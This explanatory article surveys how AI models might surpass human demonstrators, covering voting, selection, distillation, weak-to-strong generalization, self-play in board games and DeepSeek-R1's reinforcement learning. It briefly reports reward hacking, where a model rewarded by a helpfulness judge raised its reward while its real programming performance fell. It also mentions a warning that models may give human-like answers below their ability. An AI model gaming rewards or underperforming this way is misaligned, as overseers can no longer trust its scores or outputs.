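A vote fails when most of the people who write about a subject share a misconception. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* describes two other ways a model can surpass its demonstrators, skill selection and skill generalization, and tests them alongside voting. The tests use an invented world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, which could not have been in a model's pretraining data. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on paragraphs about this world written by simulated experts with partly wrong beliefs. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but stayed close to the experts' accuracy at temperature 1.

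Selection works because people tend to write more about what they know. Teachers A and B were an extreme case, since each wrote only about their better subject, and an exact copy beat them both. More generally, let w be the share of the solutions in each subject that come from the teacher who is better at it. With those teachers' scores, the copy gets 35% + 50% × w, so it passes Teacher A's 70% only if w is above 0.7.

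For two experts, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* proves that selection requires

average over the test of (r_A − r_B) × (g_A − g_B) > 0

where r is an expert's expected reward on a problem and g is the probability that the expert is the one who wrote about it. In words, the experts must write more where they are better. The two teachers satisfy this as soon as w exceeds 0.5, but between 0.5 and 0.7 the copy still scores below Teacher A. The condition is therefore necessary but doesn't guarantee success.

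In the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert correct knowledge of 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to what they knew. However, the simulated experts all strongly favoured their own areas, whereas plenty of people on the internet write at length about things they don't understand, which would make selection harder.

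Combination applies to questions that no single expert can answer. One expert may know who wrote a film, and another may know which prize that writer won, but neither can say which prize the film's writer won. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge. They then tested it on two-step questions that required facts from two experts. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a shortcut that always gives the most common answer of the right type. More varied phrasing of the single facts raised the model's score to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate step (here, the writer's name) before answering, it got more than 60% right.

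Writing down an intermediate step splits a question that no expert could answer into two questions, each of which some expert could answer. Reasoning models can do the same at every step of a reasoning trace.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect models to combine facts. A model can memorise every two-step answer separately, or it can store each single fact once and look up two in a row. The second solution is simpler once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the fixed complexity of chaining two lookups. In the experiment there were 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 facts, yet without written steps the model answered only a third of the new questions. Either chaining adds a lot of complexity for such a model, or training does not reliably find the simpler solution.

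Combining two people's knowledge may lead to a conclusion that nobody has drawn before, so this route comes closer than voting to going beyond everything people know. But every fact in that conclusion came from an expert, and the framework does not cover skill discovery.

### When predicting a text is harder than writing it

Voting, selection and combination all improve on the recorded answers. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about AI, argues that even predicting what people wrote can take more ability than they had.

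One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The writer only has to choose two primes and multiply them. A model that processes text from left to right gets the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the primes, which is much harder than multiplying them. If the primes have four digits, a model that spread its probability evenly over all 1,061 of them would have a loss of about 7.0 on the first prime, while one that could factor the product would have almost none.

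Other kinds of text are also harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which the scientists may not have been able to foresee. A news story can report events that nobody predicted. A writer may spend days revising an essay, but a model has to predict each token with a limited amount of computation.

The averaging proof still holds in these cases. The person who wrote the list of primes is in effect a demonstrator who factors numbers perfectly, because they chose the primes before multiplying them. The proof limits an exact copy to the quality of the recorded answers, and people often record answers that they could not have produced if asked beforehand. An imitator that matched such records would outperform the people who wrote them. AlphaFold's training on laboratory measurements is an example.

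The argument is weaker where the text records human judgement. Yudkowsky points out that a model learns to predict people's errors, which is different from being prone to them. An actress who plays you well enough to make exactly your mistakes isn't necessarily as error-prone as you are. That is right about her ability, but her performance still contains the mistakes. Similarly, a model might be able to add flawlessly and also detect, from the first lines of a pupil's homework, that the pupil is counting 1 as a prime. Its best prediction for the sum of the primes below 20 would then be 78 instead of the correct 77. Better prediction gives better answers only when the text is likely to contain the right answer, so someone still has to make a right answer likely through the wording of the question or further training.

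A model also doesn't necessarily acquire every ability its task requires. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT won't factor products of large primes. Text that requires rare abilities to predict makes up a tiny part of the training data, so learning to predict it lowers the total loss very little.

His boldest statement, that the prediction task is harder than being a human, drew objections in the comments and in later reviews of the post. One reviewer replied that being human is also a task without an upper limit, since cleverer people do it better. The reviewer accepted the narrower claim that human ability is not enough to predict all human text, but thought it had little practical importance by 2024 because developers were using many other kinds of training. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that people also learn by predicting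 what they will sense next. A system's training task is therefore a poor guide to how capable it can become.

In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed getting better answers from a good predictor by asking it what a person of great insight and ability would do. Even if no such person exists, he thought a good enough model could extrapolate from the people who do. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from data about ordinary people, because predicting them well requires understanding the thoughts and ideas behind what they write. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

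Extrapolation of this kind has some experimental support. Zhang and colleagues cite Decision Transformer, a model trained on records of behaviour labelled with how well each attempt went. When users asked for a better result than any in the data, the model sometimes produced one. ChessFormer could not be used to test the idea because its transcripts did not include ratings. A direct test would be to label the games with the players' ratings, train a model on players rated up to 1500, and ask it to play like someone rated 2000.

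But asking a model for genius does not add the evaluation step that Sutton finds missing, so the model could produce a proof that looks brilliant but contains a mistake. Sutskever has since put less emphasis on scale. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026.

### Learning chess from an engine

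Imitation can also reach superhuman level if the demonstrator is superhuman. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained models to reproduce the judgements of the chess engine Stockfish 16. They took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, estimating the chance of winning after it, which gave 15.3 billion examples. In play, the largest model, with 270 million parameters, chose the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

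Stockfish gets its estimates by searching through possible continuations, whereas the model evaluates each move without looking ahead. It reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.3% of their starting positions were in its training data, so memorising positions can't explain the result. The play did involve some search, though. When the model rated its top five moves above 99%, the researchers checked with Stockfish and, if its evaluation matched, played Stockfish's choice. Without this, the model sometimes played aimlessly in winning positions and failed to win.

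Against bots, the student had a rating of 2299, while Stockfish, at the setting that produced the training data, had 2713. In a tournament between the programs, the student was again about 410 points behind. Under the usual rating formula, a player that far behind can expect to score about 9% of the available points. The student's rating of 2895 came from games against people, so it does not show that the student passed its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons for its much higher rating against people. Human opponents tend to resign lost positions, the two groups of players may have poorly matched ratings, and bots may punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

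The limit here is the demonstrator's skill rather than human skill. Ruoss and colleagues say the method is unlikely to do much better than the engine that supplies the labels. They could not tell whether closing the remaining gap would take a larger model or a different design. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the team behind the chess program Leela Chess Zero, describes Ruoss and colleagues' work as distilling a search-based algorithm. Stockfish's search produced the superhuman play, and imitation transferred part of it to the model.

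The form of the demonstration also affected the result. In a comparison of smaller models, one that learned Stockfish's estimate for every legal move solved 83% of the puzzles, while one that learned only Stockfish's best move solved 66%. Scoring every move produces many more examples from the same games, and most of the difference disappeared when both models trained on the same number of examples.

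### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reversed this arrangement and gave a strong student a weak teacher. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves. First they trained a small model on correct answers. They then used its answers to new questions, including the wrong ones, to fine-tune a much larger model. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

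gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 70%, and the same student trained on correct answers 80%, the gap recovered is half.

Students almost always outperformed their teachers. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when the teacher was slightly weaker, but almost nothing when it was very weak. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%.

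The student could pass its teacher because it had already learned a great deal in pretraining, and the weak labels mainly showed it which task to perform. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting the labels would produce a perfect copy of the teacher and recover none of the gap. Their students showed signs of this. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Adding a loss term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, reduced this problem on the language questions. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, it raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

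The type of error mattered here too. In a simplified experiment, Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. In one set, the errors came from a teacher that used only some of the information available to the student, so the student could easily learn to reproduce them and barely improved on the labels. In the other set, the researchers flipped correct answers at random, and the student did much better than the labels. Shared and scattered errors differ in the same way in a vote, except that the student averages over many similar questions rather than many people's answers to the same one.

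These results do not show that a model can surpass all the people it learned from. The large language models had read human text of much higher quality than the weak teacher's labels, so they had better demonstrators than that teacher. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their task artificially easy. They partly addressed the problem by testing an image model that had learned from a great many pictures without labels, and so had never seen a better classifier's answers. An older classifier that was right 56.6% of the time labelled pictures for this student. The student reached 64.2% after learning from those labels, compared with 74.9% when it learned from correct ones.

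Theoretical work has since begun to explain when the student can outperform its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits are the quality of the weak teacher and the training objective, and warns against training the student for too long. For tasks with numerical outputs, it proves that under certain assumptions the student outperforms the teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) attributes the gains to the student correcting wrong labels and extending what it has learned to cases the labels did not cover.

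Human teachers may be harder to surpass than the small models in these experiments. The students had no earlier training in imitating small language models, and the larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less. But a model trained on human text has been trained extensively to predict what people write, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that fine-tuning a superhuman model on human labels might teach it to give the answers a person would give, even where it could have given better ones.

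## The view that trial and error removes the limit

A verifier, unlike a human label, scores only the result. A proof checker, for example, accepts any valid proof, even one unlike anything a person has written. Researchers who think discovery removes the human limit base their argument on this difference, and most of their early evidence came from board games.

### Why the reward has no built-in human ceiling

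The averaging proof doesn't apply to outcome-based reinforcement learning, because it trains the model to increase its reward instead of copying demonstrators. Ideally, the trained model would get the maximum score from the verifier on every problem, even if the writers of the pretraining text would have done badly.

Those writers still matter through the starting model. Developers often penalise drift from a reference copy of it. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, β is the strength of the penalty and p is the reference model's chance of success. The best trade-off between reward and drift then gives the trained model a chance of

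p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β at 0.1, a chance of one in a hundred rises to 99.6%, one in ten thousand to 69%, and one in a million to 2%, but a chance of zero stays at zero. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek set β at only 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest one every 400 steps. The penalty therefore restrained the model very little.

The view therefore holds only if the verifier is trustworthy and the model has some chance of success, at least on easier problems that lead to harder ones.

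Verifiers also differ in whether they can check results that nobody has reached before. A proof checker or the rules of a game can do this, but an answer key contains only answers that somebody already has. A model trained against an answer key can find a new route to a known answer, but it is penalized for a correct answer if the key is wrong. The ability it learns may still carry over to unsolved problems, but the key can't confirm this.

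### Backgammon with and without an expert

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes two backgammon programs that Tesauro built, one by imitation and the other by discovery. In backgammon, two players race their checkers around a board according to dice rolls, and landing on an opponent's lone checker sends it back to the start. Tesauro trained the first program, Neurogammon, to prefer the moves human experts had chosen. It won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad but played only at a strong intermediate level.

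The second program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself. Its network took in a position and estimated each side's chance of winning. On every turn the program tried all the legal moves and played the one with the best estimate. It then adjusted its estimates for earlier positions towards the newer estimate and, at the end of the game, towards the actual result. Sutton had developed this method, called temporal-difference learning, in the 1980s. The network's weights started random, so the first games were aimless and very long.

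After about 200,000 games of self-play, a version of TD-Gammon that received only the raw board played roughly as well as Neurogammon, which imitated experts and used features that Tesauro had designed by hand. When he added those features to TD-Gammon, it clearly surpassed Neurogammon and came close to the best human players. Version 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games and lost to Bill Robertie, one of the best players in the world, by a single point over 40 games. In 1998 the program lost a 100-game series to the world champion by eight points.

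TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For decades, experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to "slot", moving a checker from their 6-point to their 5-point. They hoped to cover it on the next turn and hold a valuable point, but 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls would hit it first. TD-Gammon gave a higher rating to splitting the two checkers furthest from home, using the 1 to move one from the 24-point to the 23-point. Experts tested this play and largely gave up slotting with 4-1 and 5-1. With 2-1, the two plays are so close in strength that players still use both.

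It is less clear how much of this was due to Tesauro's learning method. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair built a competitive player with a much cruder procedure. They started with a network whose weights were all zero, made small random changes to produce a challenger, and moved the champion's weights towards the challenger's when the challenger won. This procedure is little more than variation, evaluation and retention. Backgammon seems to suit such methods, partly because the dice force players into varied positions.

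### AlphaGo used both routes

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory. There are too many possible sequences of moves for a program to examine them all. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how DeepMind's AlphaGo narrowed them down.

The researchers first trained a network to imitate people, using about 30 million positions from games by strong amateurs. On positions it hadn't seen, it predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. They then had a copy of this network play earlier versions of itself and reinforced the moves it made in games it won. Without any search, the resulting network beat the imitation-only network in more than 80% of their games. Finally, they used self-play games to train a second kind of network to estimate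 who would win from a given position.

During a match, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations. One network guided which moves it examined, and another helped evaluate the resulting positions. The imitation network guided the search better than the reinforced one, though the reinforced one was the stronger player by itself. Silver, Huang and colleagues attribute this to people choosing a varied range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move. The network that estimated the winner, however, worked better when trained on the reinforced network's games.

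AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1 in 2016. In the second game against Lee, its search chose a move that its model of human play had given about a one-in-10,000 chance. But AlphaGo first learned from human games, so its victories could not show that a program can do without them.

### AlphaGo Zero removed the human games

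Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started again from random weights and the rules of Go. At each turn, AlphaGo Zero's network gave a probability to every move and estimated the winner. A search of 1,600 simulated continuations used these numbers to produce better move probabilities, and the program picked its move from those. After the game, training adjusted the network to reduce this loss, apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing:

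loss = (actual winner − predicted winner)² − Σ (search probability × log network probability)

The first part makes training depend on who won. The second part is the imitation loss, with the program's own search as the demonstrator. The search plays better than the network alone, so copying the search improves the network, and a better network improves the next search.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0.

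Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in the human games. On a separate set of professional games, this network predicted about 54% of the moves, while AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49%. The human-trained player was also stronger at first. But AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training, even though its network remained worse at predicting human moves. This is what one would expect from the argument against a built-in human ceiling.

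The comparison does not fully isolate the source of the moves. The human games came from amateurs, and there were far fewer of them than self-play games. AlphaGo Zero also copied the output of a search, which might have helped a network that began with human games too. AlphaGo Master began with human games and then learned by self-play. After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it in 89 of 100 games. This shows that a program can reach superhuman level at Go without human games, but not that starting with them held Master back, because Master also used features that people had designed.

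Much of that level came from search during play. The larger AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 on the researchers' scale, but only 3,055 when its network chose moves without searching. The program also mastered ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn to read them early.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours and then played 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Stockfish is clearly stronger than the average human player, and AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it had no human demonstrator to surpass.

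### What people learned from the programs

If only computers could exploit the strong moves that self-play produced, people would have gained little from studying them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million decisions that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used 58 billion simulated game patterns from a strong Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each player's move and after the program's top-rated move. They judged a decision to be better when the difference between the two was smaller.

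The professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. They also made more moves that had not appeared earlier in the record, and those new moves became associated with better decisions. This suggests that the new moves were more useful than random experiments.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the programs' influence from other changes in professional Go, although the timing makes their influence likely. Also, a Go program gave the marks, so a player who memorised programs' favourite openings would score better without understanding them. Still, the programs play much better than people, so agreement with them is a reasonable measure of quality.

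Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach specific ideas. They looked for directions in the internal activity of AlphaZero's network that separated the lines of play it chose from inferior alternatives. They kept a direction as a candidate concept only if another network could learn from examples of it and if human games represented it less well than AlphaZero's games did. Then they found chess positions in which these concepts mattered.

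Four top grandmasters each tried to solve a set of positions without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally tried new positions that used the same concepts. They saw 36 to 48 positions in all. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first.

Each stage had only 12 to 16 positions, so one extra success raises a player's score by 6 to 8 percentage points. The study also had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's lines, so the grandmasters may have improved partly because they got used to the kind of position it favours. The study is still evidence that at least some of what AlphaZero learned by self-play was unfamiliar to experts and that they could learn it.

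### DeepSeek-R1 and the same idea in language

*DeepSeek-R1* applied the argument to language models in January 2025, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns limit a model's exploration, partly because written solutions often leave out checks and second thoughts. They also claimed that human examples inherently cap the performance of a model that imitates them.

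DeepSeek's researchers tested this with R1-Zero, which skipped supervised fine-tuning and was built on a base model with 671 billion parameters. The full set of reasoning problems for the R1 project included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 programming contest questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they could not grade them reliably.

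As R1-Zero's AIME score rose, its reasoning traces grew longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. At step 8,200, the developers also doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and performance jumped. Accuracy on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, went from about 55% to 90%.

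A comparison with DeepSeek's other models gives some idea of what reinforcement learning contributed. V3 started from the same base model and went through more conventional training. The "first fine-tuning" column shows an intermediate stage of R1, when the base model had only imitated a few thousand reasoning traces.

| Test (score in %) | V3 | R1-Zero | R1, first fine-tuning | R1, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
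| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 43.2 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Programming contests (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero easily beat V3 at mathematics but was much worse at following instructions. It also beat the final R1 on the olympiad and science questions, which fits the suspicion that human-style reasoning hinders models. But V3's training included reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning, and R1 had to satisfy several other goals, so the table doesn't show whether human demonstrations caused these differences. A clean test, which the table doesn't include, would be to fine-tune the base model on human-written solutions, apply the same reinforcement learning, and compare the result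 with R1-Zero.

The base model had also seen more reasoning than the name "Zero" suggests. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many reasoning traces. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add them deliberately. The researchers say this exposure let the base model generate plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could select and improve. Sceptics ask whether such selection creates abilities or only makes existing ones reliable.

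#### Why R1 went back to demonstrations

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek says it added demonstrations mainly to make a better product. The researchers sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those that were correct and readable, and had human annotators rewrite some in a more conversational style. A language model rewrote more solutions in the same style, and people checked the results. Much of the reasoning in the demonstrations therefore came from R1-Zero, with the annotators supplying the style.

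A reward for keeping to one language also made the traces easier to read but slightly lowered performance. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that the raw traces may have potential beyond what human habits of reasoning allow. The paper offers no direct evidence for this, and the final R1 matched or beat R1-Zero on AIME and programming while writing in a more human style.

DeepSeek was equally cautious about the verifier. In one experiment, it rewarded a model for answers that a second model judged helpful. The reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used fixed rules to reward reasoning and added preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. Its researchers expect trial and error to surpass people at any task that a verifier can judge effectively, but how to scale it for tasks such as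 writing remains an open question for them.

#### Copying a strong model worked better than starting small

Once R1-Zero and its successors had found good traces, imitation transferred the skill efficiently. When DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on R1's 800,000 samples, it scored 78.1% on AIME before any further reinforcement learning, almost exactly R1-Zero's score.

DeepSeek made a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The fine-tuned model also scored higher on MATH, science questions and programming. DeepSeek concluded that smaller models gain more from copying a stronger model than from large-scale trial and error of their own.

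The smaller model, then, did better with imitation than with discovery, but the model it imitated had acquired much of its skill by discovery. The result also shows that the second condition matters. A weaker starting model produces fewer good attempts to reinforce, and in DeepSeek's earliest trials, still smaller models did not improve meaningfully on AIME.

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed several details of the training procedure and reached 50% with the same base model and half as many steps, so the 47.0% was not a fixed limit of the method. Its score was still far below the distilled model's.

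In November 2025 DeepSeek returned to the proofs it had earlier left out and released DeepSeekMath-V2. It trained a language model to mark proofs and used the marks as rewards. The system solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal standard. Developers also kept combining imitation and discovery. R1-Zero was influential because it showed how much could be achieved without fine-tuning on human solutions, but few developers have since tried to build a finished product that way.

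### What games have that most reasoning lacks

Tesauro chose backgammon partly because board games are complex but have clearly defined inputs and measures of performance. That combination is rare elsewhere, which is much of the reason AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights while R1-Zero needed a pretrained model.

The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won. Even two players who move at random produce a winner, so there is something to reinforce from the first game. This is why trial and error can do without human examples in games. A language model with random weights, however, would practically never write a program that passes its tests. Pretraining on human text gives the model a reasonable chance of success.

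A computer can also simulate millions of games of Go quickly because it doesn't have to wait for events in the real world, while a drug trial or a bridge takes years to give a result. Engineers can build simulators for some real tasks, such as driving, but they have to decide what to include. Khurram Javed, Sutton's colleague, told Sequoia Capital that people then keep finding gaps between the simulator and the world and fixing them by hand. He wants the system to learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

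Sutton made a related point in the same interview. In Go, the rules given to the program determine exactly what position follows from each move, and in mathematics the proof language Lean does the same for each step of a proof. He claimed that no system had learned such a model for itself and then planned with it, though he allowed that someone might find an odd counterexample. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, is an obvious candidate. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves and planned with those predictions, and it matched AlphaZero at Go. Javed's narrower claim is easier to defend. He said that no system had done this with abstractions it had discovered for itself, such as the idea of taking a plane to another city. MuZero planned one move at a time, and it still trained in games that it could replay any number of times.

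Self-play also supplies an opponent that improves in step with the learner. If the two are evenly matched, the learner wins about half its games, and more than 99% of groups of eight games contain both a win and a loss. By contrast, once a model solves a fixed mathematics problem 90% of the time, only 57% of groups of eight attempts contain both a success and a failure, and that proportion keeps falling as the model improves. Someone then has to find harder problems that the model can sometimes solve and a verifier can still check. Self-play raises the difficulty without human help, but only because beating a stronger opponent counts as progress in a game. Most scientific questions have no equally natural opponent.

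These differences don't cap discovery at human level, but they limit what we can infer from Go and chess about how quickly the method will progress elsewhere, or how much human text it will need to get started.

### Two companies built on the idea

David Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes his aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". According to Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026), the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion without an established product, and its work is modelled mainly on AlphaZero. In September, Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reported that the company had hired senior people from DeepMind and elsewhere and still planned to use the methods behind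 DeepMind's game-playing systems.

Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab is a smaller and more unusual venture. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reported its launch in July. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns continuously and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed conceded to Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, since storing that many parameters in memory would probably use more than 20 watts by itself. He thinks it could become possible in five to ten years.

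Their method would combine continual backpropagation with a separate learning rate for every weight in the network, so that a new example changes a few weights and leaves most existing knowledge intact. Both founders accept a role for prior knowledge. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning should be "friends", and Javed had no objection to any amount of pretraining, as long as the system keeps learning afterwards. This position is milder than the one Sutton took on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and it means that Oak Lab disagrees with the rest of the field mainly about learning after release.

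By early October 2026, neither company appeared to have published results that would test its approach. Javed expects performance under the new approach to get worse before it gets better, and says large laboratories can't accept the initial decline because they depend on their current products.

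## The view that outcome rewards only sharpen what imitation supplied

Some researchers think outcome rewards only select among solutions that a base model could already write. In their view, a model trained with these rewards solves more problems on the first attempt, but its base model could have solved almost all of the same problems with enough attempts. If they are right, any limit on what a model can learn by imitation would also limit what it can gain from later reinforcement learning.

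### Why a model needs some early successes

R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt, its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. If its chance per attempt is one in a million, its chance of at least one success is 0.0016%, and it would need about 62,500 groups of 16 attempts to expect a single success.

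Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from the reward when every attempt in a group fails, so it learns least from the problems that most need a new method.

Imitation normally supplies the early successes. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, studied a case where it had supplied very few. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to program in Q, a language for financial databases that rarely appears in public code. Its pretraining data included some Q, but it initially solved none of the 136 test problems. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of its programs that were valid Q from 3% to 89%, but the model still solved only 5% of the problems. It could improve from zero because the researchers gave partial credit for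 programs that passed some of a problem's tests.

They then repeated the training with two worked examples placed before half of the problems, and phased the examples out by the end. The resulting model solved 26% of the test problems without any examples. The original model, shown examples but not given this training, solved only 0.4%. The examples helped little by themselves, but they made trial and error about five times as productive.

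However, practice on easier problems can help a model solve harder ones, and a single group of attempts isn't enough to measure how much it helps. Researchers on both sides have tried to measure this with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

### How pass@k curves cross

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

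1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@k is the average of this over the problems in a test.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves the first with probability 0.05 and the second with probability 0.02. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first with probability 0.6 and never solves the second.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 30% |
| 8 | 24% | 50% |
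| 32 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model does far better when each model gets one attempt, but the base model overtakes it when each gets 21. Sceptics interpret such a reversal as evidence that training made the model more reliable on some problems but left it unable to solve others.

### The Tsinghua experiments

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such crossings in real models. They reasoned that a model that had learned new ways to solve problems should stay ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts both were allowed.

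For mathematics, the researchers compared base models with versions of them that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They used six tests, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to AIME 2024, and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6. For programming and for mathematics problems with images, the starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

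The same pattern appeared in all three areas. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Two models known for strong AIME results, one of them the DAPO model, began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and were still overtaken.

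The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems that it hadn't practised on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain at the first attempt came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss at 256 attempts came afterwards. The pattern has exceptions. On MATH500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH competition set, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% (five problems) after 150 steps, then fell below its starting value.

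The solved problems show the same narrowing. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one range of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

Yue and colleagues then measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model, to check whether they were unusual for that model. Perplexity is low when a model gives high average probability to each token of a text. The solutions had low perplexity, similar to that of the solutions the base model was most likely to write. This suggests that training had not changed the style of reasoning much. But the comparison used only two AIME problems, and an average over tokens could easily hide one unusual step in a long solution.

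None of the obvious adjustments to training removed the crossing. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Making 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly at high k. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's also helped slightly, so a loss of variety explains only part of the narrowing.

#### Distillation did extend what a model could solve

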